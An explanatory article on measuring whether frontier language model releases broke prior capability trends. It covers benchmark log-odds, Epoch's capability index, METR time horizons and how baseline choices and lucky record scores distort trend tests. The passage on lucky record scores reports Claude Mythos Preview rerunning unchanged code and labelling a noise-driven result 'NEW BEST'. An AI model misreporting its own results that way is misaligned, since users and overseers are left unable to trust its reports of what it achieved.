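# Measuring whether frontier language model releases broke prior trend lines

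## What counts as breaking a trend

When people describe a new language model as a leap, analysts test that description by fitting a curve to the results of earlier models and extending it to the new model's release date. This curve, called the trend line, gives the score the new model should get if the earlier pattern continued. The earlier models, the period they cover and the type of curve make up the baseline. A model breaks the trend when its score is further from the line than the ordinary scatter of results would explain.

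### Measures and models

The most common measure is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers or bugs in real software for the model to fix. The score is usually the percentage a model gets right. Because a percentage can't exceed 100, a benchmark eventually saturates, meaning that all the strong models score near the top and the test no longer separates them. To get around the limits of any single test, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4 scores 125.8 on the ECI and GPT-5 scores 150.

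Loss comes from the training process. The model processes new text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that came next, so lower is better. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. Researchers often quote the exponential of the loss instead, called the perplexity. Here it would be 4, as if the model were choosing at random among four options. *AI #196*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reports that in November 2026 OpenAI published a history of its perplexity in pretraining (the opening stage of training, on raw text) and proposed the figure as a measure for pacing the industry.

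Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a company uses to train a model. Loss and scores tend to improve as this input grows, so an unusually large training run may put a model above the trend line without any new idea.

A frontier model is one that scored higher than every model released before it on the measure in use, so a model's frontier status depends on the measure. On Epoch's index, GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, scored 150.25, just below the 150.33 of GPT-5 Pro a month earlier. It was therefore not a frontier model on that index, though the margin of error on either score is far wider than the difference.

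OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). OpenAI then released GPT-3.5 in 2022, GPT-4 in March 2023, and o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024. Epoch AI counts the o1 models as the first reasoning models, which learn, largely through rewards for good answers, to write out long working before they reply. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview came out in spring 2026 and drew attention mainly for its hacking skill. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two variants of one underlying model, on 9 November 2026. By the end of that month, OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Google had released Gemini Neon.

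### Jumps, slopes and surprises

Someone who calls one of these models a leap may be claiming that it scored above the trend line, that progress will be faster from now on, or that the model was better than they expected. These claims need different evidence, and each can be true while the others are false.

A level jump is a one-off rise above the trend line, after which progress may continue at the old pace. It counts as a discontinuity if the old pace would have taken much longer to reach the same point. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of 38 historical trends in technology, includes some very large discontinuities. For example, nuclear weapons increased the energy released per weight of explosive by roughly seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

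A slope change is a lasting change in the rate of progress. The land speed record had one when jet-propelled cars arrived. AI Impacts researchers estimated that the record was rising by 1.8 mph a year shortly before the first of these cars and by 164 mph a year afterwards. Yet they found no jump worth more than ten years of progress when they treated all the records as a single straight trend, and four when they split the records into several trends. A jump and a slope change can also happen together. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, beat the airspeed record by 19 years' worth of progress, and the record's rate of increase then went from 16 mph a year to 129.

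Epoch AI finds a slope change in the best language model score on its index, which rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year after.

Whether a result surprises people depends on what they expected. On 5 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR's researchers access to internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been growing since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The result surprised many readers. It did not surprise thezvi, who found it odd in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's staff had expected no substantial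 acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Greenblatt at least gave a number, so others can compare it with the outcome, though with some care, since a speedup in research may not be the same quantity as a speedup in scores. Someone who made no forecast can report only surprise, because they have no expected score to compare with the real one. A real break doesn't always surprise people, either. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that Epoch's faster trend began in early 2024, just when people were saying that pretraining had hit a wall.

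### Why the first new model cannot settle it

Suppose the best score on some scale has been rising by 10 points a year, from 100 to 110 to 120. The trend line puts the next year's best model at 130, but that model scores 135.

| Year | Trend line | Jump, then 10 points a year | Jump, then 20 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 130 | 135 | 135 |
| 4 | 140 | 145 | 155 |
| 5 | 150 | 155 | 175 |
| 6 | 160 | 165 | 195 |

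If the old pace resumes after the jump, the lead over the line stays at 5 points. If the pace doubles, the lead grows to 15, then 25, then 35 in the following years. In year 3, when the jump happens, the lead is 5 points in both cases, so the model's score alone can't show which case applies. If the jump is *J*, the old pace *s* and the new pace *s′*, the lead *t* years after the jump is *J* + (*s′* − *s*)*t*, which equals *J* at *t* = 0 whatever the new pace is.

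There may not have been a jump. If the pace had doubled to 20 points a year halfway through the preceding year, when the line stood at 125, the score would also have reached 135 in year 3, and every later score would match the last column too. Only a model released during that half-year could distinguish a jump from an earlier change of pace. At year 2.75, the old pace gives 127.5 and the doubled pace gives 130.

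Real scores also contain error. Epoch's interval for GPT-4 runs from 114.6 to 132.7, and those 18 points equal more than two years of progress at that period's rate of 8 points a year. Its intervals for recent models are tighter. Gemini 3 Pro, released by Google in November 2025, has a score of 154.0 with a range of about 7 points. If the scores in the table had errors of that size, a follow-up model six months later, at 140 in one case and 145 in the other, might well not show which case holds.

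Todd read Claude Mythos Preview as about six months of progress in two months, based on Anthropic's own version of the index, which includes benchmarks the company does not publish. He offered four explanations. The result might be a fluke, in which case no trend had broken. Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of training compute, which would be a level jump because it could not keep increasing compute at that rate. Or there might have been a slope change, either because the models were learning general skills that carry over to ever longer tasks or because AI was already speeding up Anthropic's researchers. Todd leaned towards the fluke and the compute, called Mythos "just a single data point", and said to watch the next one or two big releases.

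thezvi wrote in November that, on public models alone, one could still argue for a step at Mythos with the pace otherwise unchanged, but that this explanation failed once the unreleased Anthropic models on METR's chart were included. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) reexamined the chart and agreed that a jump alone does not fit, but found that a jump followed by a pace 1.63 times the earlier one fits quite well. This is one commenter's refit of a handful of points, and outsiders can do only limited analysis because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The difference between the two readings still matters for forecasts, because the more of the rise an analyst attributes to the jump, the lower the estimated slope.

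### Sparse releases

Trend breaks are hard to identify mostly because there are so few data points. Research goes on every day, but the public sees its results only when a company releases something. In Epoch's table, no model released between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 scored higher than GPT-4, and Claude 3 Opus did so by less than a point. In 2025, the record rose six times. A chart of records therefore rises in steps, with longer gaps between them in some years than in others, even if the underlying research advances smoothly.

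The right comparison for a model's score is the trend line's value on its release date, which already accounts for the time since the previous release. Comparing each model with its predecessor instead makes steady progress look like a series of jumps. If scores rise by a steady 10 points a year, a model released nine months after its predecessor scores 7.5 points higher, and one released after eighteen months scores 15 points higher, but both are on the trend line.

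A model's release date can be ambiguous, which matters most when the interval between releases is short. Todd notes in a footnote that if Mythos would take another month to be fully released, the six months of progress took three months instead of two. This cuts the apparent speedup from threefold to twofold. Over a two-year interval, an extra month would barely change the estimate.

### The order of work

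A careful assessor does things in roughly this sequence:

1. Pick a measure on which a point means the same thing at the bottom of the scale as at the top, and which leaves room above the newest model.
2. Fix the baseline (which models, what period, what shape of curve) before looking at the new score.
3. Extend the curve to the release date, with a margin of error, and measure the gap.
4. Convert the gap into time, as the years of progress that the old pace would have needed to close it.
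5. Check whether a larger training run accounts for it.
6. When later models exist, fit one curve with a constant pace and another with a breakpoint, a date at which the pace may change, and see which better predicts scores that neither curve has used.
7. Repeat the exercise with other reasonable choices and report how often the answer survives.

The analyst chooses the baseline before seeing the score, because anyone who has already seen a high score can nearly always find a set of older models that makes it look extraordinary, or ordinary. The quality of the old trend also matters. AI Impacts found 88 jumps equal to ten or more years of progress, but judged that in only 20 of them was the past trend well enough formed for the new point to lie clearly outside any plausible continuation. That judgement was subjective, and the researchers had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so the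 share would probably be no higher in a random sample.

A second study by Epoch AI is a good example of how to compare curves. Its analysts fitted several candidate curves to four measures of capability and scored each curve on data it had not seen. On three of the four measures, they found strong evidence that progress had sped up relative to a single straight line from 2023 onward, and a pair of separate straight lines scored best across those three. In a discussion of its index, however, Epoch AI acknowledges that a single breakpoint is a simplification and that real accelerations might be more continuous.

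### Why the distinction matters

Mistaking a level jump for a slope change, or the reverse, causes a forecasting error that grows with time. In the table above, the two interpretations of the same value, 135, are 30 points apart after three years, which equals three years of progress at the old pace. The distinction matters in practice because the rate at which progress accelerates determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's response to METR's assessment, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

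The definition of a trend break also affects safety commitments, because Anthropic's policy calls for stronger precautions if the pace of progress doubles and AI's own contribution plausibly explains much of the increase. Waiting for a second and third model to confirm the new slope is statistically sound, but the research that produced those models is over by the time anyone can plot them. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic came to acknowledge this delay in its stock market listing documents. In October 2026 the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

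## Choosing a measure that stays on one scale

A raw benchmark percentage is a poor basis for a trend line, because a point near the floor or the ceiling represents more progress than a point in the middle. Epoch AI divides a benchmark's range into three regions. A model whose ability is far below the test's difficulty scores at the floor, which is usually 0%, or 25% by guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options. A model whose ability roughly matches the difficulty scores in the middle, where its score rises as it improves. A model whose ability is far above the difficulty saturates the test.

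### Floors, ceilings and log-odds

Suppose a company releases one model a year and each is better than the last by the same amount. Their scores on one benchmark might run 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The yearly gain starts at 3 points, grows to 23 and shrinks back to 3. A straight line fitted to the first four scores will make the fifth model look like a leap, and the last four scores alone will make progress look like it is stalling, even though the pace never changed.

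The usual remedy is to convert each score into log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of questions the model gets right. The odds are 1 at 50% and 1.5 at 60%, so moving from 50% to 60% is a gain of ln 1.5, or 0.41 units. The odds are 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%, so moving from 90% to 95% is a gain of ln(19/9), or 0.75 units. On this scale, the five-point gain near the top is almost twice as large as the ten-point gain in the middle. This makes sense because going from 90% to 95% halves the errors. The yearly models above improve by one unit every year in log-odds.

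Converting scores to log-odds doesn't fix a saturated test. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, and just below it one more correct answer changes the log-odds a lot. On a 100-question test, going from 50 to 51 correct adds 0.04 to the log-odds, while going from 98 to 99 adds 0.70. On a multiple-choice test, the analyst should also rescale the scores before converting them, so that the score expected from guessing counts as zero.

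Faulty questions lower the score that a perfect model can reach. If the answer key is wrong for 4% of the questions, a model that answers everything correctly scores 96%. A model that scores 95% on this test has measured log-odds of 2.9, but it has answered 99% of the sound questions correctly, which gives log-odds of 4.6. Faulty questions therefore hide progress among the strongest models. A model that scores above 96% on this test has probably seen the answers.

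Leakage of test questions into the training data has the opposite effect, since it can raise a model's score without making the model more capable in general. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, points out that a company can train towards the tasks behind METR's time horizons by accident, because the topic of every task is public. On a chart, leakage looks like a level jump on one benchmark but not on others.

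Results also depend on the harness, the software that manages a model's tools and memory during a test. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports two scores for the model on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments that people can all solve. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for managing what the model keeps in its context. In log-odds the scores are 0.5 and 6.9, a gap about as wide as that between 4% and 96%. An analyst who plotted older models in the Standard harness and Astra in the other would find a large trend break caused by the harness. The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, so a trend line has to use that score.

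### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI combines benchmarks into the ECI with a method close to item response theory (IRT), a branch of statistics that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treat each benchmark as if it were one question and predict a model's score on it as

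score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the score is 50%. The slope *α*, which IRT calls discrimination, sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The log-odds of the score are *α*(*C* − *D*), so the index in effect applies the log-odds transform to many benchmarks at once, each with its own zero point and slope.

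In the paper, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has one of 2.65. The formula gives them scores of 83% and 93% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and 12% and 90% on one with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 4. The steeper benchmark separates them far better, but it could not separate GPT-2 from GPT-3, because both would score about 0%.

Overlap between benchmarks connects old models with new ones. Suppose an old model scores 50% on benchmark X and 12% on benchmark Y, and a new model that nobody ever tested on X scores 73% on Y. The old model's log-odds are 0 on X and −2 on Y, so if both slopes are 1, Y is two units harder than X. The new model's log-odds on Y are 1, which puts its capability three units above both the difficulty of X and the old model's capability. Its predicted score on X is therefore 95%.

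Epoch AI's researchers make all such comparisons together. For the paper, they had 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They dropped any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. They then started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, and used least squares to adjust them until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty on extreme values.

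This leaves the scale undetermined. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving every slope. The paper fixes the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older common-sense benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public ECI uses the same approach but rescales the results to make them easier to read. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is 1.05 units in the paper and about 24 points on the ECI, so one unit equals about 23 points. Because the zero is arbitrary, only differences between scores are meaningful, and GPT-5's 19% higher score doesn't mean it is 19% more capable than GPT-4.

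### Where the index is weak

One number can't describe a model completely. Ho and colleagues compared their formula's predicted scores with actual scores and found an average R² (the share of variation the predictions account for) of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. Some of the errors followed a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports the same kind of specialisation across most generations of Claude, although the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores. A release can therefore break the trend in coding while staying on trend in the general index.

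The index also measures difficulty by how models perform relative to one another, so it isn't directly tied to what people find hard. Its difficulty estimates are least certain for the newest benchmarks, because hardly any model does well on them yet. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates these difficulties. That matters most for the first model to make progress on such a benchmark, which is often the model being tested for a trend break.

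Estimates for models released before 2023 are weaker still. These models all score at the floor on modern benchmarks, so their estimates depend on a few older tests such as MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. Epoch AI takes the scores on those tests from outside sources, which generally didn't use the same set-up for every model. Even GPT-4's margin of error is more than twice as wide as Gemini 3 Pro's. The index is therefore a poor tool for deciding whether GPT-3 broke a trend.

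In November 2026 Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian model. In their report on the change, Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry list two gains, better-justified estimates of uncertainty and the ability to compare models directly. The 2025 paper set its error bars by changing one model's capability until the fit became 5% worse. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it doesn't assign a probability to the resulting range. A Bayesian model estimates a probability for every possible value of every capability, so an analyst can calculate how likely it is that GPT-5.1 is weaker than GPT-5 Pro, which two overlapping intervals can't show. The same calculation could give the probability that a new model lies above the trend line. Since the revised index comes from a different statistical model, a trend line should take all its scores from one edition.

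### How METR's time horizon works

METR's unit, the 50% time horizon, is easier to understand. It is the length of software task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the procedure and re-analyses the data.

METR's Time Horizon 1.1, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. They include writing a function and training a classifier, and each comes with instructions and a program that scores the result. METR times software engineers as they attempt the tasks, typically with about four attempts per task. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's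 estimate.

Each AI then attempts the tasks several times on its own, and the scoring program records each attempt as a success or failure. The time the AI takes isn't part of the measure, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for 12 hours.

Finally METR fits a curve for each model:

log-odds of success = *a* − *b* log₂ *t*,

where *t* is the human time in minutes, *a* reflects the model's ability, and *b* is the amount of log-odds the model loses each time the task doubles in length. Success reaches 50% where the log-odds are 0, so the horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*) minutes. Take a model with *a* = 4 and *b* = 0.5. It succeeds on 88% of 16-minute tasks and on half of 256-minute tasks. Its 80% horizon, where the log-odds must be 1.39, is only about 37 minutes. To stop large families from dominating, METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so nine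 similar tasks count as three.

The same model can therefore have a horizon of four hours or 37 minutes, depending on the success rate chosen. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that the 80% chart looks much less alarming. He is right that horizons are shorter at 80%, but the choice affects the trend less. If *b* is the same for all models, the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is constant, so both grow at the same rate. Nguyen and Fithian found that a fit with one shared *b* predicted unseen results better than METR's original version on 11 of 12 tests.

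A horizon also depends on the task suite used to measure it. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles and compares it with a curve in which success decays exponentially with human time. Both methods rank the models in nearly the same order and give horizons of the same order of magnitude, but the figures depend on the human times and the kind of task, so a four-hour horizon in mathematics is not equivalent to one in software.

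Even METR's suite has changed. When METR moved to version 1.1, it re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. It left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 partly because they would have needed large changes to the harness. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the earlier version covers models from 2019 to November 2025. Anyone who wants a line from GPT-2 to the present has to join the two versions and should check that the join doesn't create a break.

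### Does human time measure difficulty?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the 228 tasks and 26 AIs by replacing the straight line with a flexible curve that all the AIs share. In a second version, they also estimated each task's difficulty from the pattern of successes and failures, as IRT does.

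The curve is close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. In that range, human time barely predicts how hard a task is for AI, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is about as easy for a model as one that takes 3 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

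To check that the new curves weren't fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families into five groups and predicted each group from a curve fitted to the other four. Their curves predicted better than the straight line on all 12 tests. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era, and for some of these the corrected horizon fell outside METR's 95% interval. For the strongest models the curves nearly coincide. The correction substantially changes how much progress a chart shows around 2023 and 2024 but has very little effect for 2026.

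Their other result is more reassuring for testing trends. When they rescaled the ability estimates from their IRT version to fit METR's chart, the estimates matched METR's published horizons with an R² of 0.996, better than the corrected horizons did. So METR's chart may plot AI ability well even if its labels in minutes are somewhat off, and a test for a trend break needs even steps of ability more than accurate minutes.

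This assumes that the human times are sound, which Nguyen and Fithian say they took for granted. But Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its own peers on unrealistic tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) suggests that the measured times are too short for a typical person, because METR rewarded speed and averaged only the successful attempts. If an error like this is the same proportion for short and long tasks, it makes every horizon too short by that proportion but doesn't change the trend's slope.

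Random errors have a different effect. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a November re-analysis of METR's run records, shows that if each recorded time is the true time plus noise, the fitted curves become too flat and the distances between models come out too large. Its sensitivity analysis puts the exaggeration at 5.8% and 10.9%. If the recorded time is instead a typical value, with the true times scattered around it, the distances don't change. Even in the first case, the exaggeration is small beside the margins of error on individual models, and because it stretches the whole scale evenly, it can't create a bend in the trend.

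Errors in task times could create an apparent break in the trend if they grow with task length, and the longest tasks have the least reliable times. Of the 31 tasks in the suite that METR estimates at eight hours or more, only five have measured times, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The other 26 times are estimates, and the newest models' horizons depend on them.

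### Why the newest models are hard to measure

To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that these ran short with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2 two months earlier, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The interval spans more than three and a half doublings, and its lower end is below the estimate for GPT-5.2, so the result does not establish that progress was speeding up, as many people took it to.

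Running each model more often would hardly improve precision, because a second attempt at a task usually repeats the result of the first. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if repeated attempts were independent, as the simple fit assumes, a model would pass all its attempts or fail all of them on about 60% of tasks. The real figure is 83%. Precision therefore depends on the number of tasks, and there are few long ones.

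The shortage isn't limited to METR. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a separate suite that tests how well models do without writing out their reasoning. Astra nearly saturated the suite, so the researchers could narrow its 50% horizon only to between 8 minutes and an hour.

One solution is to measure the time horizon at a higher success rate. Marcus correctly notes that METR's suite still has plenty of headroom at 80%. The 80% point falls among shorter tasks, where METR has more tasks and better data on human completion times, so the 80% horizon is the safer basis for a trend test of models from 2026.

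METR has also extended the suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November 2026, adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, some of which require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On tasks that a program can check, progress continued on the same exponential trend.

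The longer tasks give METR something the strongest models can fail, but they may not extend the old scale evenly. A month earlier, Nguyen and Fithian had warned that there is no reason in advance to expect longer tasks to keep the nearly straight relation between human time and difficulty. If difficulty flattens again beyond 30 hours, models will cross that range quickly, and the chart will show an acceleration that comes from the tasks.

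The update also adds an index, the MCI, which has its own modelling method and scale. An analyst can't append MCI values to a line of time horizons, and can use them for a trend test only once enough older models have MCI values.

### Matching the measure to the question

For two models released a few months apart, a single benchmark scored in log-odds is often enough if both models score in the middle of the range and ran in the same harness. For general progress since GPT-4, the ECI is the best choice because saturated benchmarks can be replaced without restarting the scale. A claim about one field needs a narrower index, and Epoch AI publishes versions of the ECI for mathematics, software and hacking (the Cyber-ECI).

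Loss is the measure to use for questions about pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and then a large improvement up to GPT-6.2. Loss alone would not have revealed the gains from reasoning models, which came from later stages of training. Loss also depends on the test text and on how a model splits text into tokens, so figures from different companies aren't on the same scale.

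The time horizon is the natural measure for long software tasks, and when METR has no usable figure for a model, analysts often convert the model's ECI score into one. Ho and colleagues found that capability predicted the logarithm of the horizon with an R² of 0.85. Their formula implies that the 50% horizon doubles with about every four index points, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives about five for the 80% horizon. The conversion works for models inside the measured range. Naam reports that Todd used Anthropic's index in a similar way to estimate that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd's estimate extrapolates to task lengths for which METR has almost no measured human times, so it can't serve as independent evidence of a break in the horizon trend.

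Naam's larger complaint is that none of these measures describes ordinary work. He compared them with data that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their own companies. Models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted its figure upwards, and about nine minutes at Google. Horizons converted from the ECI were 33 and 41 times longer. Some of that gap arises because METR's times are for a skilled programmer new to the problem, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. A constant gap wouldn't affect a trend test, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts. If that continues, a model could break the trend on every benchmark without a comparable jump in the work people give it.

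## Choosing the baseline

After choosing a measure, the analyst has to decide which earlier models, dates and curve to compare the new model with. These decisions can matter more than the new score. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the report of test results published with the model), Anthropic estimated that its pace of progress had risen by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3. The estimates used the same scores and differed only in the date at which the analysts let the trend bend.

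In general, a flatter baseline makes a new model look more like a break, and a steeper one makes it look more ordinary.

### Which models to include

Fitting the trend line to every model uses the most data, so one odd score has little effect. But companies also sell small, cheap models that were never meant to match their best, and these pull the line down. A new flagship then scores well above the line simply because the line averages flagships with small models. If the share of small models grows each year, the line also flattens, which widens the gap further.

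Another option is to use only flagship releases, such as GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5. They are similar in purpose, but there are very few of them. GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index and came out 29 months later, a rate of 10 points a year. Epoch AI found a rate of 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, so a line through the two flagships does not show the acceleration. OpenAI also decides which models get a new number, and it has a reason to save one for a model that does unusually well.

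Anthropic takes each model's highest score across thinking and effort settings, then drops any model that doesn't raise the company's record. This suits safety work, where the concern is the most capable system at each date.

However, a record-only baseline ignores releases that follow a jump without surpassing it. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026), Anthropic released Opus 4.7 to the public in April, when only a handpicked group of companies had the stronger Mythos Preview. Anthropic put Opus 4.7 about 1 point above the line through its earlier models and Mythos Preview 5.8 points above it. But Opus 4.7 doesn't affect Anthropic's estimate of the change in pace, because it is not a record. Neither does Opus 4.8, which Anthropic (2026) reported in May did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. Models like these could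 help show whether the old pace had resumed.

### Why record scores are often lucky

A measured score is the model's true ability plus an error, which may be positive or negative. A positive error makes a record more likely, so record-setting models, on average, score above their true ability.

The highest of several scores tends to overstate ability, and the bias grows with the number of scores. If two equally able models take a test whose errors have a standard deviation of σ, the higher score will on average be 0.56σ too high. The best of four will be 1.03σ too high, and the best of eight 1.42σ. On an index with σ = 2 points, the best of eight equally good settings would on average be 2.8 points too high, which is more than two months of progress at 15 points a year. This calculation assumes independent errors. Settings of one model answer the same questions, so the real bias is probably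 smaller, and a high-effort setting may score highest because it really is better.

Anthropic's system card includes an example of the same effect in another kind of measurement. A user asked Mythos Preview to make a program faster. After finishing, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran identical code. The median time was about 7.58 microseconds. One run of the unchanged code took 7.473 microseconds, roughly two standard deviations faster, and the model recorded it as "NEW BEST".

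The table shows how luck can affect a trend. Six models come out three months apart, and each is 2 points better than the last.

| Model | True ability | Measured score | Record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| 2 | 102 | 107 | Yes |
| 3 | 104 | 104 | No |
| 4 | 106 | 105 | No |
| 5 | 108 | 108 | Yes |
| 6 | 110 | 111 | Yes |

A chart of the records rises 7 points in one quarter and then 1 point over the next three, so it looks like a leap followed by a stall. An analyst who also includes models 3 and 4, which that chart omits, can see that model 2's score was probably a fluke. Retesting each record-setter on fresh questions also helps, because luck on one set of questions doesn't carry over to the next.

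If the upward bias in record scores is the same at every date, it raises the whole trend line without changing its slope. If companies release more models each year or test each one in more settings, the bias makes the slope steeper, because recent records are then the best of more attempts. A company that tested one setting per model in 2023 and eight in 2026 would appear to have sped up slightly even if it hadn't.

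### One developer or the whole industry

A company's own earlier models are the natural baseline for judging whether that company has sped up. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which proposes minimum safety limits that all AI companies could share, compares each company with itself to detect AI accelerating research inside it. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi also considers comparison "within Claude" the correct approach.

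A trend line fitted to a single company's models has few data points. Anthropic's line through its record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6 has eight. Such a line also mixes progress with catching up. A company that starts behind can improve quickly by adopting methods that others have already shown to work, so its next model may be far above its own trend without being remarkable for the industry. Once the catching up is part of the baseline, the line is steep, and a real acceleration is harder to see.

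An industry-wide trend line has more data than a single company's, but it is at or above every company's own record at each date, so the same model stands out less against it. Anterola and colleagues accept an industry-wide slope as an alternative and list an industry-wide baseline as a next step. It would be hard to build one from Anthropic's version of the ECI, because only a few shared tests and models connect Anthropic's scores with everyone else's.

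### Which years and which curve

A long baseline window includes more models and gives a more precise slope, while a short, recent one better reflects the current rate of progress. If progress has already sped up, the long window gives the lower slope, so a new model appears further above the trend line.

The type of curve fitted to the data also matters. Suppose the best models of four successive years have time horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. A straight line fitted to the hours predicts 9.5 hours for the fifth year. If the doubling continues, the fifth model reaches 16 hours and appears to break the trend by a wide margin, but a straight line fitted to the logarithms predicts exactly 16. Anterola and colleagues therefore recommend taking logarithms of any score that grows exponentially.

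If the baseline curve is flexible enough to bend to each new record, no model ever breaks the trend. Anthropic checked for a poorly chosen curve by refitting the whole index as of each past release date, using only the data available then. If most models looked like breaks when they came out, the baseline was the problem, but if only the newest does, the case for a break is stronger.

### Which date, and whether unreleased models count

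Release dates are public, but a model can start helping a company's researchers as soon as it is available internally. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use that earlier date, but they use the release date because companies don't always disclose the internal one.

If the wait between the two dates is always the same, using release dates shifts the trend line sideways without changing its slope. If the wait gets longer, for example because safety testing takes more time, recent progress looks slower than it was. If the wait gets shorter, recent progress looks faster than it was.

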